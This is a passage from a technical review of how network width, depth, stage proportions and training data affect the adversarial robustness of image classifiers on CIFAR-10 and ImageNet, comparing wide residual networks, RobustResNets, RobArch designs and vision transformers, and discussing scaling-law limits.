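From the second row down, wider networks classify more clean images correctly, but a slightly smaller share of those images remain correctly classified under attack. Robust accuracy still rises because the gain in clean accuracy outweighs this drop.

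*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) concerns perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every perturbation within the budget, whether or not that class is correct. According to Huang, Wang and colleagues, its results show that wider networks are less stable and need stronger regularisation during training to compensate. A wider network can be less stable and still have higher robust accuracy, so whether width helps robustness depends on the measure and on how the network is trained.

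### Parameters or computation?

The largest network in the table, called WRN-34-R, was more robust than a standard WRN-34-12 of about the same size. With TRADES, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.46%, compared with 51.83%. But equal size does not mean equal computation. A 3 × 3 convolution with $C$ input and output channels, applied to a representation of $m\times m$ positions, has

$$9C^2 \text{ weights} \quad\text{and needs about}\quad 9C^2m^2 \text{ multiplications}.$$

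On CIFAR images, $m$ is 32 in the first stage and 8 in the last, so the same number of weights requires 16 times as much computation in the first stage as in the last. Moving capacity from the last stage to earlier ones therefore makes a network slower without making it larger. Huang, Lu and colleagues count 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12.

In their own training runs, WRN-34-R reached 53.23% under AutoAttack, WRN-34-12 reached 51.97%, and WRN-46-14, which needs 18.6 billion operations, reached 52.63%. Shrinking the last stage therefore gained about 1.3 points over a network of equal size (WRN-34-12) and 0.6 points over one that needs equal computation (WRN-46-14), although WRN-46-14 has almost twice as many parameters as WRN-34-R.

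With standard adversarial training, using the best checkpoint instead of the last raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about three percentage points, while this redesign raised it by less than one. WRN-34-12 reached 49.18% at its best checkpoint and 46.06% at the end of training, and WRN-34-R reached 50.03% and 46.75%. Comparisons between papers that choose checkpoints differently can therefore be misleading.

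### Deep and narrow

Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated the search on a larger scale, with 343 combinations of depths and 512 of widths. They too found that total depth or width predicted robustness poorly and that the best networks had a small last stage. On average, the stages of those networks had depths in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

With these proportions fixed, they varied the balance between depth and width at equal computation. If $D$ is the total number of blocks and $W$ the sum of the three widening factors, the share of depth is

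$$r_D = \frac{D}{D+W}.$$

Robust accuracy rose with $r_D$ up to about 0.7, a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3, and then fell quickly. The standard networks are much wider for their depth. WRN-28-10 has twelve blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its $r_D$ is $12/(12+30) \approx 0.29$. For WRN-70-16, $r_D$ is 0.41.

The smallest network built by this rule, WRN-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. It was more robust than WRN-70-16 while using one fourteenth of the parameters and one eighth of the computation.

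The 7:3 ratio compares the total number of blocks with the sum of the widening factors. These have different units, so the ratio does not mean that 70% of the computation goes into depth, and it would change if one counted layers instead of blocks. It applies only to three-stage networks. An earlier attempt by Huang, Wang and colleagues to combine depth and width had failed, but they combined the settings that worked best separately, without trading one for the other at fixed computation.

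RobustResNets are a family of networks made by applying the scaling rule to the new block. The table compares the smallest and largest with standard networks that need about the same computation. All were trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62 | 51.66 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 85.46 | 54.42 |
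| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 85.51 | 52.80 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 87.10 | 56.29 |

The new design helped more than the increase in size. Making the standard network seven times larger added 1.1 points, while the new design added 2.8 points to the small network and 3.5 to the large one. The gains under AutoAttack are close to those under PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain them.

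### Why theory gives no single answer

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the harm from excess capacity with a bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a network of $n$ layers with random Gaussian weights, where layer $j$ has $h_j$ units and weights of standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

With fixed σ, the bound grows with width, and it grows exponentially with depth whenever the factors exceed 1. But standard initialisations give wider layers smaller weights. He initialisation, for example, sets $\sigma_j=\sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$, so if all layers have the same width, each factor is $2\sqrt2$ at any width. We can therefore infer little about width from the bound without knowing how the size of the weights changes with it.

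Huang, Wang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant of trained networks by attacking each image and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. The estimates only partly fit the bound. Narrowing the first stage lowered the estimate for that stage but not for the whole network. WRN-34-R had a lower overall estimate than WRN-34-12, even though its first and second stages are wider. The researchers acknowledge that their theory covers only adjacent layers, and they conjecture that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

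In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) study how width, depth and initialisation affect average robustness, not the worst case that an attacker looks for. They prove that extra width hurts when the network has few parameters relative to the data and helps when it has many. When training is "lazy", meaning that the weights barely move from their starting values, the effect of depth depends on the initialisation. Depth helps with LeCun initialisation but hurts with He initialisation, which has twice the variance.

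Part of the reason may be that, in a plain ReLU network, each layer with LeCun initialisation halves the expected squared size of the gradient, while He initialisation preserves it. A deep LeCun network therefore responds weakly to any change in its input, which makes it stable but not necessarily a good classifier. Adversarial training of a residual network with batch normalisation differs greatly from this setting, so the theorem does not contradict the finding that deep, narrow networks do better.

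### The same questions on ImageNet

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, each with close to the 26 million parameters of ResNet-50. To save time, they compared designs using Fast-AT, which trains on single-step FGSM examples for 15 epochs, and then trained the final networks with standard adversarial training.

ResNet-50 has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Changing these to 5, 8, 13 and 1 raised accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33% under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. A small last stage thus helped, as it had on CIFAR-10. Deeper, narrower networks did better until training broke down through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists FGSM but loses its robustness to PGD.

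That limit on depth may come from Fast-AT as much as from the architecture, because training on PGD examples is less prone to this failure. The limit also depended on network size. When the team enlarged their network to 46 million parameters, adding depth gave 42.06% and adding width gave 41.43%. At 104 million, widening the medium-sized network gave 43.81%, while the deeper alternatives reached at most 43.09%.

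*RobArch* also tested DenseNet-style dense connections. The best version reached 30.73%, compared with 30.43% without them. Wu and colleagues had found that DenseNets make good surrogates, so dense connections may matter to an attacker who computes gradients on a network, even though they hardly affect the network's own robustness.

In *Robust Principles*, the same group replaced fixed depths with a general rule. For a network with $n$ stages, they average the ratio of width to depth over all stages but the last:

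$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ the number of channels in its 3 × 3 convolutions. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in its first three stages, so its average is $(64/3+128/4+256/6)/3 = 32$. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5.

The ImageNet range agrees with the CIFAR-10 rule more closely than their different formulas suggest. In WRN-A1, widening factors of 5 and 7 give 80 and 224 channels in the first two stages. With 14 blocks in each stage, the average width-to-depth ratio is $(80/14+224/14)/2 = 10.9$, which is inside the ImageNet range. For WRN-28-10 it is 60. Two teams using different data, block types and training methods arrived at similar proportions, which supports deep, narrow networks more strongly than either study alone.

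The next table shows how Peng and colleagues built up their design from ResNet-50 with Fast-AT. The stem, the part of the network before the first block, reduces the image's resolution. They widened the stem and postponed some of that reduction.

| Cumulative change | Clean (%) | PGD, ε = 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| + depth and width | 57.85 | 33.87 |
| + stem | 58.00 | 34.90 |
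| + SE | 60.22 | 36.43 |
| + SiLU | 62.02 | 39.65 |

With standard adversarial training, the complete design raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. Depth and width account for about a third of this gain, and SiLU for another third. The design also did better than WRN-101-2, a standard network with five times as many parameters, which reached 42.00%.

The final networks in the two papers have the same parameter counts and identical clean and AutoAttack accuracies at all three sizes. They are apparently the same models or nearly the same, so the two papers are not independent confirmations of each other.

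### Convolutional networks and transformers

In 2023, the XCiT family of vision transformers had the best published AutoAttack results on ImageNet. The table compares XCiT with *RobArch* networks of equal size under an attack budget of 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Parameters | RobArch | XCiT |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 70.17 / 44.14 | 72.34 / 41.78 |
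| 46 million | 71.88 / 46.26 | 74.04 / 45.24 |
| 104 million | 73.44 / 48.94 | 73.76 / 47.60 |

The convolutional networks were one to two points more robust, and the transformers were somewhat more accurate on clean images. Some training methods trade one for the other, so the two types of network performed about equally overall. In an earlier comparison that *RobArch* cites, a ResNet-50 with GELU activations reached 35.51%, and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, reached 35.50%.

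The training recipe can matter more than the type of network. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, was only 10.51% accurate under ten-step PGD after Fast-AT. With a recipe designed for such models, it reached 41.60% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Swin-T, a transformer, also did badly with Fast-AT. *RobArch* attributes these poor results to the optimiser and learning rate, since most such models need different settings from a ResNet. Training every architecture the same way is therefore not automatically fair, but if each has its own recipe, the differences in robustness cannot be attributed entirely to architecture.

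### Architecture against data and computation

The largest improvements on CIFAR-10 came from training on images generated by a diffusion model. Peng and colleagues trained standard and redesigned networks with and without these images, so the effects of the redesign and the images can be compared. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | WRN-28-10 | Redesigned | WRN-70-16 | Redesigned |
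|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.45 | 51.96 | 50.19 | 52.13 |
| TRADES | 51.79 | 52.10 | – | – |
| With 1 million generated images | 61.66 | 65.11 | 65.02 | 66.33 |
| With 50 million generated images | – | – | 70.69 | 71.07 |

The larger network improves by almost 21 points in total, from 50.19% to 71.07%. The redesign contributes 1.9 points (9% of the total) if it is made first and 0.4 points (2%) if it is made last. For the smaller network, it contributes about 3.5 of almost 17 points, or a fifth, in either order.

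How much the smaller network gains from the redesign depends on how it is trained. With TRADES and no generated images, the redesign added only 0.3 points, below the one to three points that Peng and colleagues describe as consistent. A better loss function can apparently provide much of the gain that the redesign adds to standard adversarial training.

Block design, depth and width probably account for about a tenth of the progress on CIFAR-10, and perhaps a fifth in smaller networks. The rest comes from data, training methods and computation, whose effects these experiments do not separate. The recipe with generated images also uses a different loss, averages the weights during training and needs far more computation.

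Network size is partly a matter of computation, and its benefit depends on the training data. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 1.7 points with standard adversarial training and 3.4 with a million generated images. Design can replace some of that size, since the redesigned WRN-28-10 with a million images matched an ordinary WRN-70-16 with seven times as many parameters.

It is uncertain whether better data makes architecture less important. The gain shrank in the larger network but not in the smaller one. Huang, Lu and colleagues' results suggest that it shrinks. RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-28-10 by 2.8 points with basic training and by 1.9 with the longer method. With 500,000 extra images, it beat the best WRN-28-10 result they list by 0.9, but the last two comparisons use figures from other teams, whose training differed in other ways.

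On ImageNet, the redesign added nine points to ResNet-50 without extra data. Changing the architecture could help more there because ResNet-50 was designed for clean accuracy and its proportions were far from the robust range.

### How far scaling can go

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defences. In early 2024, the redesigned WRN-70-16 held its best CIFAR-10 result, with 71% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then reached 74% using a wide residual network with standard blocks and SiLU activations, trained on 300 million generated images.

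To see what further scaling could achieve, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images from seven generators. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, which is zero for a perfect generator. If $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images, their formula for the loss under attack simplifies to

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}.$$

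The constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs. The exponent ε here is not the perturbation budget. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but only better images reduce the third. The formula's only architectural variable is the number of parameters, so it cannot show whether a deep, narrow network would do better than a wide one of the same size.

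A simpler fit gives the best way to split additional computation between a larger network and more images. With the lowest-quality generated images, the best network size grew as computation to the power 0.73 and the number of images as computation to the power 0.27. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be 5.4 times larger and the number of images 1.9 times larger. With a much better generator, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, which give factors of 3.6 for network size and 2.7 for images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that computation had been split poorly in earlier record-setting models. They matched the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying images.

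With perfect images and unlimited scale, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Coming close would take about $10^{30}$ operations, at least a hundred million times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network required. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, but it strongly suggests that scaling alone will not be enough. They conclude that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures.

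They also tested people on the images AutoAttack had used to fool their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. In about a tenth of cases, the perturbation had changed the small CIFAR image so much that its original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but if the estimate is right, a network that agreed perfectly with human judgement would score only about 90% on this benchmark.
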